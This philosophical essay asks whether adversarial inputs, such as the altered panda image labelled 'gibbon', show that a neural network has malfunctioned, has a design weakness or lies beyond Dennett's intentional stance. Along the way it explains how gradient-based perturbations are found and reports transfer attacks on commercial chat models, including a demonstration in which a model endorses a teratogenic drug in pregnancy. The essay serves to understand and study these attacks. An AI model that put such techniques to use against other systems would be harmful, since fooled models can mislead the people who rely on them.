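# Adversarial inputs and Dennett's real patterns: malfunction, noise or a limit of the description

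## What are Dennett's stances and real patterns, and what is an adversarial input?

An adversarial input is an input that someone has chosen, usually by automated search, to make a particular machine-learning model err or act out of character. In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph of a panda. They shifted the numbers that make up the picture up or down by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. Nobody looking at the two pictures would notice a difference. GoogLeNet, a program that gives each picture one label from a fixed list, labelled the original correctly but, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports, labelled the altered copy a gibbon with high confidence.

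It was easy to say that GoogLeNet took the original picture to show a panda and answered accordingly. It is harder to say what the network was doing when it answered "gibbon" for the altered picture. It might be broken, like a calculator with a faulty chip. The gibbon answer might be an exception to ignore, since any rough description of a complicated thing has a few. Or it might have been wrong all along to say that the network "took the picture to show" something, or at least wrong for pictures of this sort.

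Choosing between these requires a view of what it is for a system to have a belief. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) held that a system has beliefs and goals if describing it that way captures a real regularity in its behaviour. If he was right, a method that reliably makes such descriptions fail is evidence about whether the system has those beliefs.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

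Dennett's standard example is a person playing against a chess computer and trying to predict its next move. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways the player can do this.

The player can read the program and work out which move its instructions produce. Dennett calls this the design stance. The player can take it at several levels of detail, from routines that generate strategies down to individual transistors, and at every level assumes that each part works as designed.

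If a part fails, the prediction fails too. To foresee that failure, the player needs the physical stance, which predicts from the machine's actual physical state and the laws of nature. People mostly use it for breakdowns, as when they predict that typing will do nothing because the machine isn't plugged in. In principle, the player could also use it to predict the computer's next move by tracing the input energies through the circuits to the printed reply, but that would take an absurd amount of work.

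Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design. An opponent's best hope was to work out the most rational move, given the rules and the aim of checkmate, and to expect the machine to make it. This is the intentional stance. In philosophy, "intentional" describes any state that is about something, such as a belief about the position of a bishop, and not only things done on purpose. The player ascribes information to the machine, such as where the pieces stand or that its opponent cannot see four moves ahead, and goals, such as winning pieces and defending the king. The player then asks what it would be reasonable for the machine to do. Dennett considers it a small step from there to calling the information "beliefs" and the goals "desires".

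One person can take all three stances toward the same machine without contradiction. Dennett assigns the intentional stance to the machine's opponent, the design stance to someone redesigning its program, and the physical stance to its repairman.

What matters most for the panda is the extra assumption that the intentional stance carries. The design stance assumes that the parts work. The intentional stance assumes this and also assumes that the design is a good one, so that a machine in working order will pick the rational move. Its predictions can therefore fail even when nothing has malfunctioned: every part does what the design requires, and the result is still something no rational player would do. Dennett's phrase for these cases is "design weaknesses and lapses", and he adds that nobody can foresee them from within the intentional stance. (How many of them it takes before a predictor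 should give the stance up is a further question.)

Goodfellow and colleagues judge image classifiers by much the same standard. An 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the range from black to white. They argue that it therefore "is not rational" for a classifier to respond differently to two pictures that differ by less than that at every point. In Dennett's terms, a prediction that assumed the classifier was rational fails for the altered panda. That alone doesn't show whether some part of the network also malfunctioned.

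### When a belief is real

In 1971 Dennett set aside the question of whether the chess computer really has beliefs. His definition required only that ascribing beliefs to the machine helps to explain and predict what it does. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) took up the question directly and defended what he called a mild realism. He wrote that beliefs are "quite real enough to call real" as long as talk of beliefs keeps predicting behaviour as well as it does.

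This puts him between two other positions. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if there are matching structures in the brain, something like sentences in an inner language. Richard Rorty, on Dennett's reading of him, held that the pattern is only in the eyes of the beholders. Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which nobody could find by cutting an object open but which help predict how it will move. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) quotes a similar claim from Dennett's earlier essay "True Believers", that belief is "a perfectly objective phenomenon" but only someone who adopts the predictive strategy can discern it.

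For Dennett, data contain a real pattern if some description of them takes fewer bits than listing the items one by one, whether or not anyone has found that description. To reproduce the data exactly, the description must also list the exceptions, which adds to its length. Someone who does not need an exact copy can leave the exceptions out and tolerate them as noise. Dennett shows how far this can go with printed bar codes spoiled to different degrees by stray dots.

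Predicting what people will do from their beliefs takes far less work than predicting it from physics. Anyone can predict that a person will duck when a brick flies at them. Making the same prediction from physics would mean tracing photons from the brick to the eye and chemical signals from the optic nerve to the motor nerves, which Dennett calls intractable. But predictions based on beliefs are sometimes wrong and often vague. In chess, Dennett estimates that someone using the intentional stance can usually rule out only about ninety percent of the legal moves.

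An image classifier fits this scheme. "It names the animal in the picture" is a short description that stands in for an enormous table of pictures and labels. If the classifier labels most photographs correctly, the description captures a real pattern in its answers. The altered panda is an entry in the table for which the description is wrong, and it is unusual because someone searched for it.

### What it means to search against a network

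A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations arranged in layers. A network that labels pictures takes in each one as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer produces a score for each label. Training sets the weights by repeatedly running labelled examples through the network, measuring how wrong the scores are and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the error. Language models learn from text in the same general way. They take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and produce a score for each token that might come next.

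The calculation used to adjust a classifier's weights during training can also be used to adjust a picture. Someone can keep the weights fixed and calculate which small change to the pixels increases the error most. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, expressed this as an optimisation problem. Given a classifier *f*, a picture *x* and a wrong label *l*, the task is to find the smallest change *r* such that *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*, with every pixel still in its permitted range. An exact solution is hard to compute in general, so they used a standard numerical method to approximate it.

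Goodfellow and colleagues offer a simple calculation to explain why such small changes are enough. A single unit multiplies *n* inputs by *n* weights of average size *m* and adds up the results. If every input changes by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, each change raises the sum, which grows by ε*mn* in total. With 150,000 inputs and ε at 0.007, the sum grows by 1,050 times the average weight size. If the directions were random instead, most of the changes would cancel, and for weights of equal size the sum would typically shift by about 3 times that size.

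This is a fact about a single linear unit. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesize that deep networks, which have many layers with non-linear steps in between, still behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. Their main evidence is that a one-step search built on this assumption works very well and needs little computation. On handwritten digits, the search made one type of network misclassify 89.4 percent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent.

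### Altered images, gibberish strings and glitch tokens

Slightly altered images, like the panda, are the oldest and best-studied adversarial inputs. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines such an input in the usual way, as a natural-looking input that results from a small, well-crafted change to a real example and makes the model give the wrong output. Because the change is so small, it is awkward to ascribe beliefs to the model in these cases. A person can check that the picture still shows a panda, so a hard or ambiguous picture cannot explain the error.

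Language models have a counterpart in optimised strings, which are sequences of characters found by automated search that usually look like gibberish. These strings can push a model's output towards something the searcher picked in advance, even though they carry no message for a human reader. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, note that automated search is less effective on text than on images, because text is made of discrete units, and that people attacking language models by hand still did better than the automated methods. The strings pose a different problem from the altered panda, because it is often unclear what a sensible reader should do with nonsense, whereas the panda has an obvious right answer that the classifier misses.

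A glitch token is an entry in a language model's vocabulary that rarely appeared in the model's training data and that causes erratic output when it appears in a prompt. Someone only has to find a glitch token, not compose it. Glitch tokens result from how developers build vocabularies and training sets, and this affects whether the erratic output counts as a malfunction.

### From the first reports to current models

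Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in 2013. For every network they studied and every sample they tried, they found a nearly indistinguishable image that the network got wrong. They had expected the networks to be stable under small changes, since a tiny change to a picture does not normally change what it shows. One of their figures shows pictures that the classifier AlexNet had labelled correctly. After hardly perceptible changes, it labelled all of them "ostrich". They say they chose the pictures at random and did not select among the results afterwards, so the figure probably does not show only rare successes.

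They also compared their altered digits with digits under ordinary random noise. The network classified none of the altered digits correctly, but it classified 51 percent of the noisy ones correctly, even though the noise was more than ten times as strong as the alterations and left the digits hardly readable. When they gave altered images made for one digit classifier to another, the second classifier's error rate ranged from 2 to 87 percent, depending on the pair. Some images also caused errors in networks trained on entirely different examples.

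The obvious remedy is to add such images to the training set with the right labels. Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the error rate on their altered digits from 89.4 to 17.9 percent this way, though the network still assigned high confidence to its remaining wrong answers.

More than a decade later, nobody has a full solution. Rando and colleagues write that even the "toy" version of the problem, in which the attacker may change each pixel only by a tiny fixed amount, remains largely unsolved. Larger training sets have not solved the problem either. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Plesner and colleagues (2025) studied 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, and they write that deep networks remain vulnerable despite advances in architecture and training.

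The same goes for the chat models that people use every day. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 describing an altered picture of a panda as a dog, and an altered picture of a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings. These are illustrations, so they show that such errors can happen but not how often.

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, report success rates for attacks on commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. They had no access to the models' inner workings, so they used a 2016 technique to search for adversarial images against freely available image networks, then showed those images to the commercial models. Across hundreds of attempts at two kinds of task, between 22 and 100 percent succeeded, depending on the model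 and the task. In one demonstration, a model approves a drug that causes birth defects as safe to take in pregnancy.

Unlike GoogLeNet, these models return whole paragraphs, which would be reasonable, helpful answers if the question were about a different picture. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that the models can be working "exactly as intended" when this happens, and they locate the fault in what the models perceive.

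## When does Dennett say to stop explaining a system by its beliefs and goals?

In 1971 Dennett described two ways that predictions can fail when they are based on assuming a system is rational, and one of them involves no malfunction. People often leave out this case when they summarise his advice as treating a system as rational until it malfunctions, then turning to its physics. By that rule, a network that answers "gibbon" to a picture of a panda must be either broken or still behaving rationally.

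### Malfunction and design weakness

A breakdown can defeat a prediction from the design stance, and only the physical stance can foresee it. (Dennett allows one exception, for machines that someone builds to fail after a certain time, since their breakdown is part of the design.)

A prediction from the intentional stance can also fail because the system is poorly designed. Suppose a chess program counts pieces well but gives too little weight to the safety of its king. It will sometimes leave the king exposed when a good player wouldn't. This will surprise an opponent who expected the rational move, but not a programmer who worked through the instructions line by line, because the machine did exactly what the program required.

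| State of the machine | Prediction from the design | Prediction from beliefs and goals | Stances that can foresee the move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parts work, design is good | holds | holds | all three |
| Parts work, design is weak at this point | holds | fails | design, physical |
| A part has broken down | can fail | can fail | physical |

A malfunction can therefore make both design and intentional predictions fail, but a design weakness makes only intentional predictions fail. Someone who runs into a design weakness needs to know how the program works but can still ignore the voltages.

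The altered panda picture looks like it reveals a weakness in the network's design. Goodfellow and colleagues found the picture by calculating with the network's own weights, and that method depends on the network doing its arithmetic correctly. This interpretation assumes that the network's "design" is the arithmetic it performs. If the design is instead what its developers wanted it to do, then whether the picture reveals a design weakness depends on a theory of function.

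Dennett draws the line less clearly in *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981). He writes that someone who knows what a computer is designed to do will predict its behavior correctly except in cases of "physical malfunction", and that only the physical stance will help with an alarm clock that someone has pumped full of liquid helium. This matches the 1971 paper. But later in the essay he lists fatigue, malfunction and "design imperfection" together as things that no believer escapes, and says that they lead to situations the intentional strategy cannot describe. He compares these situations to a partly melted amplifier, for which nobody could draw a wiring diagram.

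That list is consistent with the 1971 paper, since the intentional stance needs both assumptions and works less well when either is false. But it doesn't establish the one-rule summary, though a quick reader could take it that way, because it doesn't specify which stance the predictor should use next. The comparison with a melted amplifier also suggests physical damage even where the only trouble is a poor design.

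Much later, Dennett used "malfunction" in a wider sense. In *The Evolution of Misbelief*, McKay and Dennett (2009) count an artefact as malfunctioning if it fails to work as its designer intended and warranted, under the conditions the designer had in mind. The cause may be a flaw in the design. In one of their examples, a computer that solves physics problems with Newton's laws is asked for the mass of an apple near the speed of light. It runs smoothly and gives a wrong answer. McKay and Dennett call this limit forgivable if the designer knew about it and advertised it, but they call the same wrong answer a malfunction, "in this rather peculiar sense of the word", if the designer meant the program to solve physics problems of every type.

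In the 1971 sense, the Newtonian program has a design weakness whatever its advertisement promised, because every instruction ran correctly. That narrower sense is the one to use for choosing a stance, since the advertisement makes no difference to how one would predict the program's answer.

### What to revise before giving up

A failed prediction alone is not a reason to leave the intentional stance. Dennett describes what people actually do when someone's behavior seems senseless. They first change their view of what the person knows, supposing that he didn't hear, doesn't know English or didn't see the car. They may also change their view of how much he wants one thing compared with another. They question whether he is rational only when such adjustments fail, and they stop predicting him from beliefs and goals altogether only in extreme cases.

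Even then people rarely turn to physics. If they have watched the person long enough to know how he responds, Dennett thinks they can adopt "a species of design stance". His example, in the language of the time, is an asylum attendant managing a patient who compulsively does the opposite of whatever anyone suggests. The attendant uses what he has learned about which suggestion produces which response, rather than reasoning with the patient.

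The assumption of rationality comes last in this order because withdrawing it puts every prediction in doubt, while correcting one ascribed belief changes a few. Dennett points out that ascribing beliefs to something is useless unless one also supposes that it draws the conclusions that follow from them. Otherwise nothing rules out its doing "something utterly stupid" in the face of those beliefs.

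Another of Dennett's examples shows that different exceptions need different explanations. He would bet that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five. He allows for a few who mishear, are being difficult or make a slip of the tongue. The mathematicians who mishear have different information from the rest, and the difficult ones have different goals, so the intentional stance can account for both. A slip of the tongue is harder to explain this way, because the mathematician knows the answer and wants to give it but says something else.

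A person can see the panda in the same altered pixels the classifier was given, which counts against the usual first repair, which is to suppose that the classifier lacked information. In *True Believers*, Dennett notes that people are slow to accept ignorance of this kind. They would need an extraordinary story to believe that someone who watched a gun being loaded didn't know it was loaded. The next repair would be to suppose that the classifier has a goal other than naming the animal, which amounts to proposing a different pattern in its answers. A less drastic option is to say that the classifier had plenty of information and came to a false belief about the image.

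### Can a false belief explain the wrong label?

Dennett accepts explanations of this type, and one of his examples is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of a line make it look longer or shorter than it is. He uses it against the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who wanted to predict behaviour without mentioning beliefs. Suppose someone has used rewards to train a man to press the button under the longer of two pictures of pencils or cigars. If the training had simply taught him to choose the picture that is actually longer, the illusion should have no effect on him. But everyone expects him to press the button under the picture that *seems* longer.

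Here a misleading input makes the man do the wrong thing, and the intentional stance easily predicts the error. His goal hasn't changed and he is still rational. McKay and Dennett similarly point out that our eyes are working properly when a straight stick looks bent in water.

Deliberate deception does not by itself put an adversarial input beyond the intentional stance. Dennett says that people go on ascribing beliefs to a mouse after they have "tricked it into some stupid belief". In *True Believers* he includes deliberate fraud among the origins of false belief, along with illusion, hallucination and failing memory. He requires a story of how the false belief arose, and the story must consist mainly of true beliefs. For example, a man believes something false because Jones told him so, and because he correctly believes that Jones is clever and did not mean to deceive him.

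One could say that the classifier believes the altered panda is a gibbon. How much this predicts depends on how much the system can do, and GoogLeNet only returns a label and a score. If an observer ascribes the belief after seeing the label "gibbon", it predicts little that the observer hasn't already seen. Dennett's example of such an empty ascription is saying that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. The lectern does stay put, but everyone already knew it would, and someone chose the belief and desire to fit.

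The proposal works better for the chat models that Zhang and colleagues attacked. These models gave long answers that would have suited a different picture, so someone who knows what the attacker wanted the model to see can predict much of what it will write. If a model mistakes a picture of a panda for one of a dog, one can expect advice about walks and dog food. Attributing a false belief helps predict the model's behaviour, as it does with the man with the buttons.

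Attributing a belief to the network is much less help in predicting which pictures will produce that belief. With the Müller-Lyer figure, the predictor can look at the arrowheads and tell which line will seem longer, because it seems longer to the predictor too. With Jones, the predictor knows what Jones said. But the altered panda picture looks the same as the original, so a person can see nothing in it that suggests a gibbon. Ranking pictures by how hard they are for people to make out would even give the wrong order, since Szegedy and colleagues' digit classifier coped better with heavy random noise than with faint alterations found by search. Predicting which pictures will fool the network requires its weights, or those of a network that behaves similarly.

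"It takes the panda for a gibbon" therefore reasonably describes what happens after the error, at least in a system that uses the result, but it doesn't explain the error. Dennett allows for such partial cases, writing that the less adaptable a creature's behaviour is, the more people hedge when they ascribe beliefs to it. A duckling follows the first moving thing it sees after hatching, and people say that it "believes" the thing is its mother, with the word in scare quotes. GoogLeNet's "belief" about the gibbon also belongs in scare quotes because, with its weights fixed, the network will give the same answer however often someone shows it the picture.

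### The creature that reasons well about some subjects

Sometimes changing individual beliefs isn't enough, because the fault is in how the system reasons. Dennett considers this case using modus ponens, the rule that lets one infer "B" from "A" and "if A, then B". Even a mouse seems to follow it. The mouse believes that there is a cat to the left, and that if there is a cat there, it had better not go left, so it goes right. The mouse only has to get from those two beliefs to the conclusion, without reciting any logic.

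A creature might follow modus ponens on some subjects and not on others, drawing the right conclusions about food and predators but never about the weather. Dennett says that one can still describe it by replacing modus ponens with narrower rules, each covering that step for a subject on which the creature does draw the conclusion. A rule for predators might lead directly from "there is a cat to the left" to "go right".

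Each such patch makes the description fit the known cases again, but it replaces a general rule with narrower ones that yield no predictions about subjects on which nobody has yet observed the creature. Every new subject therefore requires new observations. As the imperfections pile up, Dennett writes, prediction becomes "more and more cumbersome and undecidable", because one can no longer count on beliefs, desires and actions to go together as they should. Eventually the predictor has dropped the assumption of rationality and is working from the design stance.

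This is as close as the 1971 paper comes to giving a rule for when to stop, and it doesn't include a test or a maximum number of errors. People stop using the intentional stance gradually, as the repairs start to take more effort than the predictions are worth.

Adding "except about the weather" patches the description of the imaginary creature because its failures all concern that subject. Anyone can apply this exception without knowing how the creature works inside. The images that AlexNet misclassified as ostriches had nothing in common that a viewer could name, so no exception that simple would cover them. Excluding certain kinds of picture would not have helped either, because Szegedy and colleagues' search succeeded on every sample. The exception would have to mention pixel values and weights, and someone who predicts from those has already moved to the design stance.

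Dennett also thinks theorists have a reason to leave the intentional stance even when it predicts well. A theorist who says that one part of a brain sends a "message" to another assumes that something is clever enough to read it. Dennett calls this a loan of intelligence, which the theorist must eventually repay by showing how parts that understand nothing do the reading. He therefore thinks theory builders should move towards the design stance whenever they can. Saying that a chat model mistook a panda for a dog may be enough for someone who only wants to predict what it will write next, but anyone who wants to know why it made the mistake will eventually have to look at its design.

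### Stich's objection

The philosopher Stephen Stich thought this account of error was wrong even about people. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay he wrote around 1981, Stich (2011) starts from the fact that people are not ideally rational, yet everyone still talks about their mistakes in terms of beliefs. For example, we might say that an astronaut put his craft into a spin because he miscalculated, or because he forgot about the gravity of an asteroid he could see through the window. Both explanations rely on what he believed, and neither seems odd.

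Stich's best-known example is a boy at a lemonade stand who gives him two cents too little in change. If Dennett were right about the order of repairs, a customer would first wonder whether the boy thinks a quarter is worth only 23 cents, or whether he wants to cheat. Stich's first thought is instead that the boy isn't yet very good at doing sums in his head. Similarly, when people fail the deceptively difficult puzzles that psychologists use to study reasoning, observers assume that they understood the instructions, wanted the right answer and made a mistake.

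Stich also finds an ambiguity in Dennett's claim that no coherent intentional description fits an imperfectly rational person. The claim is true by definition if "intentional description" means a description of an ideally rational system, but false if it means ordinary talk about beliefs, because we can coherently say that a man has miscalculated his bank balance. Stich adds that Dennett's stricter notion would make nonsense of the psychology of human reasoning, which describes predictable errors almost entirely in terms of beliefs.

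One possible defence appeals to evolution. If natural selection has made creatures that mostly form true beliefs, departures from rationality should be rare. Stich replies that selection favours useful beliefs, which may be false. An animal that gets sick once and then avoids everything resembling what it ate will hold many false beliefs about food and may do very well. Even a method that usually gives true answers need not be rational, because it may work only in familiar surroundings. This also applies to trained classifiers, because training rewards any method that labels the examples correctly. A high score on ordinary photographs therefore doesn't show that the network used a method a rational judge of pictures would accept.

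Stich thinks people ascribe beliefs by comparing others with themselves. They have no difficulty with familiar mistakes, because everyone makes them, but they struggle with mistakes they cannot imagine making. He describes a factory worker, Otto, who has memorised the instruction to evacuate the building if a red light flashes. The light flashes and Otto does nothing. He says he remembered the instruction, saw the light and was paying attention, but it never occurred to him to order the evacuation. Nobody would accept this explanation. In cases like this, people do look for a hidden motive or missing information, as Dennett says.

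### Dennett's reply, and errors that someone provokes

In *Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology*, a 1981 paper that Stich quotes, Dennett grants that everyone predicts other people partly from generalisations learned from experience, which add to the predictions made by assuming rationality and sometimes correct them. But he insists that the assumption of rationality is the underlying framework. In *True Believers* he describes the procedure as starting from perfect rationality and revising downward, and he leaves the harder problems of irrationality to a separate paper, *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981).

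The idea of learned corrections deals fairly well with the lemonade seller. Experience teaches that young children often get sums wrong, but everything else the customer expects still depends on the boy being sensible. He knows what the coins are, wants to give the right change, and will probably hand over two more cents if someone points out the mistake. There may be no good answer to which false sum he believed when he made it. Dennett accepts this kind of gap in *True Believers*, where he writes that when people seem to contradict or deceive themselves, there is sometimes no fact about exactly which beliefs they have.

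Stich is still right that people often blame a reasoning error first, and the 1971 paper leaves little room for that. Adding the learned generalisations brings Dennett's position much closer to Stich's, as Stich says of the softer of the two views he finds in Dennett. They still disagree about whether explanation by beliefs and goals rests on an ideal of rationality. Stich doubts that anyone knows what such an ideal would require, for example whether a frog ought to believe that there is an insect to its right or only that there is food.

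One of Dennett's own examples suggests that this reply can also cover errors that someone produces on purpose. In a footnote that Stich quotes, Dennett gives a typical prediction of a lapse: "He'll forget all about your knight after you move the queen". A player who moves the queen for that reason is provoking the error by relying on what the opponent will notice and forget. Swindlers use similar knowledge of what their victims believe and want. Dennett's reply covers these cases as well as it covers the lemonade seller, because the person who sets the trap is also using the intentional stance, with some lore about human weaknesses added.

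Searching for an altered panda picture that fools a network doesn't require treating the network as having beliefs. The search uses the network's weights and a measure of error. There are some useful generalisations about such attacks, for instance that pictures that fool one network often fool others. But this is a generalisation about networks and pictures, and a predictor couldn't use it to work out what the model overlooked or why, as they could with "forgets the knight".

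Dennett says in a footnote that generalisations about lapses should become predictions from the design or physical stance once someone gives them rigorous support. The error on the altered panda is already predicted that way, since researchers had the calculation from the start and never had a rough version in terms of beliefs. So Dennett's reply to Stich does not make the error explicable from the intentional stance. Stich's account doesn't either, because nobody can imagine looking at that picture and seeing a gibbon.

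Both accounts allow different explanations for different parts of a chat model's behaviour. We need the design stance to explain its mistake about the picture, but what it writes afterwards often makes sense if we treat the model as holding a false belief.

Dennett's reply to Stich is weakest on how often such errors occur. Dennett held that we can ascribe beliefs to a system only if its beliefs are true "in general, normally, more often than not". Lore about children's mistakes with sums is compatible with that condition because children run lemonade stands in ordinary circumstances, where nobody picks the sums to cause mistakes. But someone who can search for altered pictures can make a classifier wrong as often as they like. Dennett's reply doesn't settle whether those errors count when judging if a system's beliefs are true "more often than not".

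## Is anything broken when an adversarial input works?

People build image classifiers to name what pictures show, so GoogLeNet failed at its only task when it labelled a picture of a panda "gibbon". If a kitchen scale showed two kilograms for a one-kilogram bag of sugar, its owner would call it faulty without asking how it worked inside. This is the simplest argument for calling adversarial errors malfunctions, and it fits the broad sense of "malfunction" that McKay and Dennett allowed in 2009.

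The case is stronger under the philosopher Maarten Franssen's definition of malfunction, which Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) discuss in *On malfunctioning software*. For Franssen, a scale malfunctions if something about it gives anyone who wants to weigh things a reason not to use it. Similarly, an image filter that strangers can defeat with invisible changes gives a website owner a reason not to use it.

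It also matters that the failure is easy to repeat. Floridi and colleagues point out that malfunction concerns what an artefact can do, so one bad performance proves little. A missile in perfect order may miss its target, but one that cannot hit its target is defective. A single wrong label might be a miss, but Szegedy and colleagues' search found adversarial inputs for every sample they tried, which looks more like an inability to label such inputs correctly.

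Floridi and colleagues add a qualification that weakens this support. If engineers designed the missile for slow aircraft, its inability to hit a modern jet is not a sign of a fault. An incapacity is a malfunction only relative to a thing's purpose, and a neural network's purpose is hard to state.

### Sound mechanisms in the wrong circumstances

The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander explain function by history. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but pumping is their function because the pumping of earlier hearts explains why hearts exist today. A heart that cannot pump still has that function, so it is a defective heart and not just a lump of muscle. Millikan, whom Floridi and colleagues quote, takes it as obvious that members of such categories "can always be defective". For Neander, a part works properly if it can still produce the effect that selection favoured,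 and otherwise it malfunctions.

Whether a mechanism can do its job depends on the conditions it is in. A healthy swimmer's lungs take in no oxygen under water, but nothing is wrong with them. Air is among their normal conditions, meaning the circumstances in which lungs did the work evolution selected them for. Normal conditions need not be common. Few sperm cells ever meet an egg, but an egg is among the normal conditions for what sperm cells do. A mechanism is defective if it fails even when its normal conditions hold. To find out whether the swimmer's lungs are defective, one can bring the swimmer to the surface and see whether they work there.

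GoogLeNet passes a test of this sort, because it labels the panda correctly once the alteration is removed. That suggests the mechanism is sound and the circumstances are abnormal. Dennett gives a reason to expect such cases. In his 1971 paper, he argues that natural selection lets us assume that creatures respond appropriately to "at least some of the more common event-types" in their environment. He claims nothing about rare events, and a pattern of changes computed from a network's own weights would hardly ever occur by chance.

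The comparison with the swimmer is imperfect because everyone can tell water from air, but the altered panda looks exactly like the kind of picture GoogLeNet classifies well. If an input counts as abnormal just because it causes an error, no mechanism can ever count as defective, so we need some independent reason for calling an input abnormal.

### Which failures can software have?

Floridi and colleagues argue that software hardly ever malfunctions in the strict sense. They distinguish two ways artefacts go wrong. An artefact *dysfunctions* if it does its job less reliably or less well than one can justifiably expect of its type. A car's starter motor with a few missing teeth dysfunctions because it usually starts the car but occasionally fails. An artefact *misfunctions* if it can do its job but has a harmful side effect that it need not have. Their example is a film camera that takes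 good pictures but overheats and may burn the photographer.

As long as the hardware works, they argue, a copy of a program cannot dysfunction, because every copy carries out the same instructions and none can do worse than the others. If a programmer means to write a program that multiplies *x* by *y* but writes one that adds them, every copy adds perfectly, and the mistake lies in the design. A single copy cannot misfunction either, since any side effect will appear in all of them. For example, an update to the game EVE Online stopped thousands of computers from starting because it used a file name that the operating system needed, and every copy of the update had this fault.

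They do allow that a whole type of software can misfunction, but only compared with a possible program that does the same job without the side effect. Even then, they doubt that this is genuine malfunction, because it always results from an error in the design or the specification. Two of the three had already argued in *Miscomputation* (Fresco and Primiero, 2013) that malfunction, as philosophers of technology use the term, is only one way a computation can go wrong.

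GoogLeNet's error fits the argument about copies. Anyone who runs the same weights on working hardware will get "gibbon" for the altered panda. If a faulty disk had changed some of the weights, that copy's outputs would differ from the others', and a fresh download would fix the problem. The attack on the panda, by contrast, depends on an intact copy.

It's awkward to say that the whole type misfunctions, because that would make the wrong label a side effect, and labelling is the network's job. An overheating camera still takes the picture, but GoogLeNet mislabelled it. Floridi and colleagues also require that the harm be avoidable without extraordinary effort. By this test, an oven that scorches the kitchen floor misfunctions, because other ovens don't, but a car that pollutes does not, as long as no comparable clean car is available. Rando and colleagues report that even the toy version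 of the adversarial problem remains largely unsolved, so for now the weakness of image classifiers is more like the car's pollution than the oven's scorching. If someone built an equally accurate network that resisted such attacks, GoogLeNet could count as misfunctioning even though it hadn't changed.

Other philosophers reject the argument about software altogether. De Haas and Houkes (2025) argue in *Can't Software Malfunction?* that it presupposes what they call "complete control". They write in a summary on their website, *Understanding Software* (2025), that the argument takes software to be self-contained and to determine what the machine does. They think this is untenable for modern software and computers. There is generally no single clear answer to what failed, why it failed or who could have foreseen it.

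Their objection is especially strong for neural networks. The programmer who added instead of multiplying typed the wrong sign and could have noticed it, but nobody typed GoogLeNet's weights. Anyone who attributes the network's error to its design still has to say what that design was.

### Three standards for a design that nobody wrote

A list of weights is not a design in Dennett's sense. In 1971, he did not count a diagram as a design if it carried no information about what the parts it depicted were for. GoogLeNet's weights are a complete diagram of this kind. They determine its output for every input, but don't show what any particular weight is supposed to do.

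In *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010) find that Dennett is unclear about where the functions come from. He often mentions a designer, such as the programmers of the chess computer or "Mother Nature". Elsewhere he insists that the designer's intentions don't matter, as when someone buys an old iron to use as a doorstop. They therefore split the design stance in two. In the *intentional designer stance*, the predictor assumes that a rational designer gave the parts their functions. In the *teleological design stance*, the predictor assigns the functions relative to the predictor's own purposes. For example, engineers who investigate a gas explosion may conclude that a light switch functioned as a detonator, without supposing that anyone designed it as one.

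GoogLeNet's developers can count as the designers of the network as a whole, since they made it to label pictures, but not of a particular weight, because they didn't choose it. A researcher who decides that some unit in the network detects fur is therefore taking the teleological stance. But an attacker taking that stance may treat the network as a device for labelling pandas as gibbons, which it does very well, so "malfunction" then means only that the network didn't do what the observer wanted.

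Vermaas and colleagues also report an ambiguity that Millikan noticed. A prediction from the design stance can start from what a thing is actually disposed to do, or from what it is supposed to do. For the altered panda image, the network's actual dispositions lead to the prediction "gibbon", while its intended function leads to "panda". If its design is taken to be what it is supposed to do, the prediction is wrong, and by Dennett's 1971 rule the answer could have been predicted only from the physical stance. But it can be predicted from the network's arithmetic alone. Someone who just wants a prediction should therefore start from the actual dispositions.

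To judge whether the network is working properly, we need a standard it could fail to meet. One candidate is what the developers wanted. GoogLeNet's developers wanted it to name whatever a picture shows, so its mistake on the altered panda is a failure by this standard, as is every mistake on an ordinary photograph. Customers and engineers usually talk this way. But wanting a thing to do something doesn't make that its function. If it did, any product would be defective whenever its makers hoped for too much. Floridi and colleagues avoid this problem by asking what one can justifiably expect of the type. A cheap dart gun that often misses is working properly if other guns of its type miss as often. Szegedy and colleagues had some reason to expect stable networks in 2013, but nobody who knows the later results can still justifiably expect that, so this standard is weaker than it first seems.

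A narrower standard judges the network only by its training objective, the formula that measures its error on the training examples. If none of those examples is an altered picture, no answer to an altered picture can change the score, so by this standard "gibbon" is neither a success nor a failure. After Goodfellow and colleagues added altered images of digits to their training set, the objective penalised the kind of error that remained. It had not penalised such errors before, although the researchers presumably wanted correct labels all along.

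The third standard is what training actually selected, which is the standard closest to Millikan's and Neander's theories. Each weight has its present value because of how earlier adjustments affected the error on the training pictures. The analogy with evolution is loose, since evolution sorts among many individuals while training gradually adjusts a single network, but in both cases past effects explain the present state.

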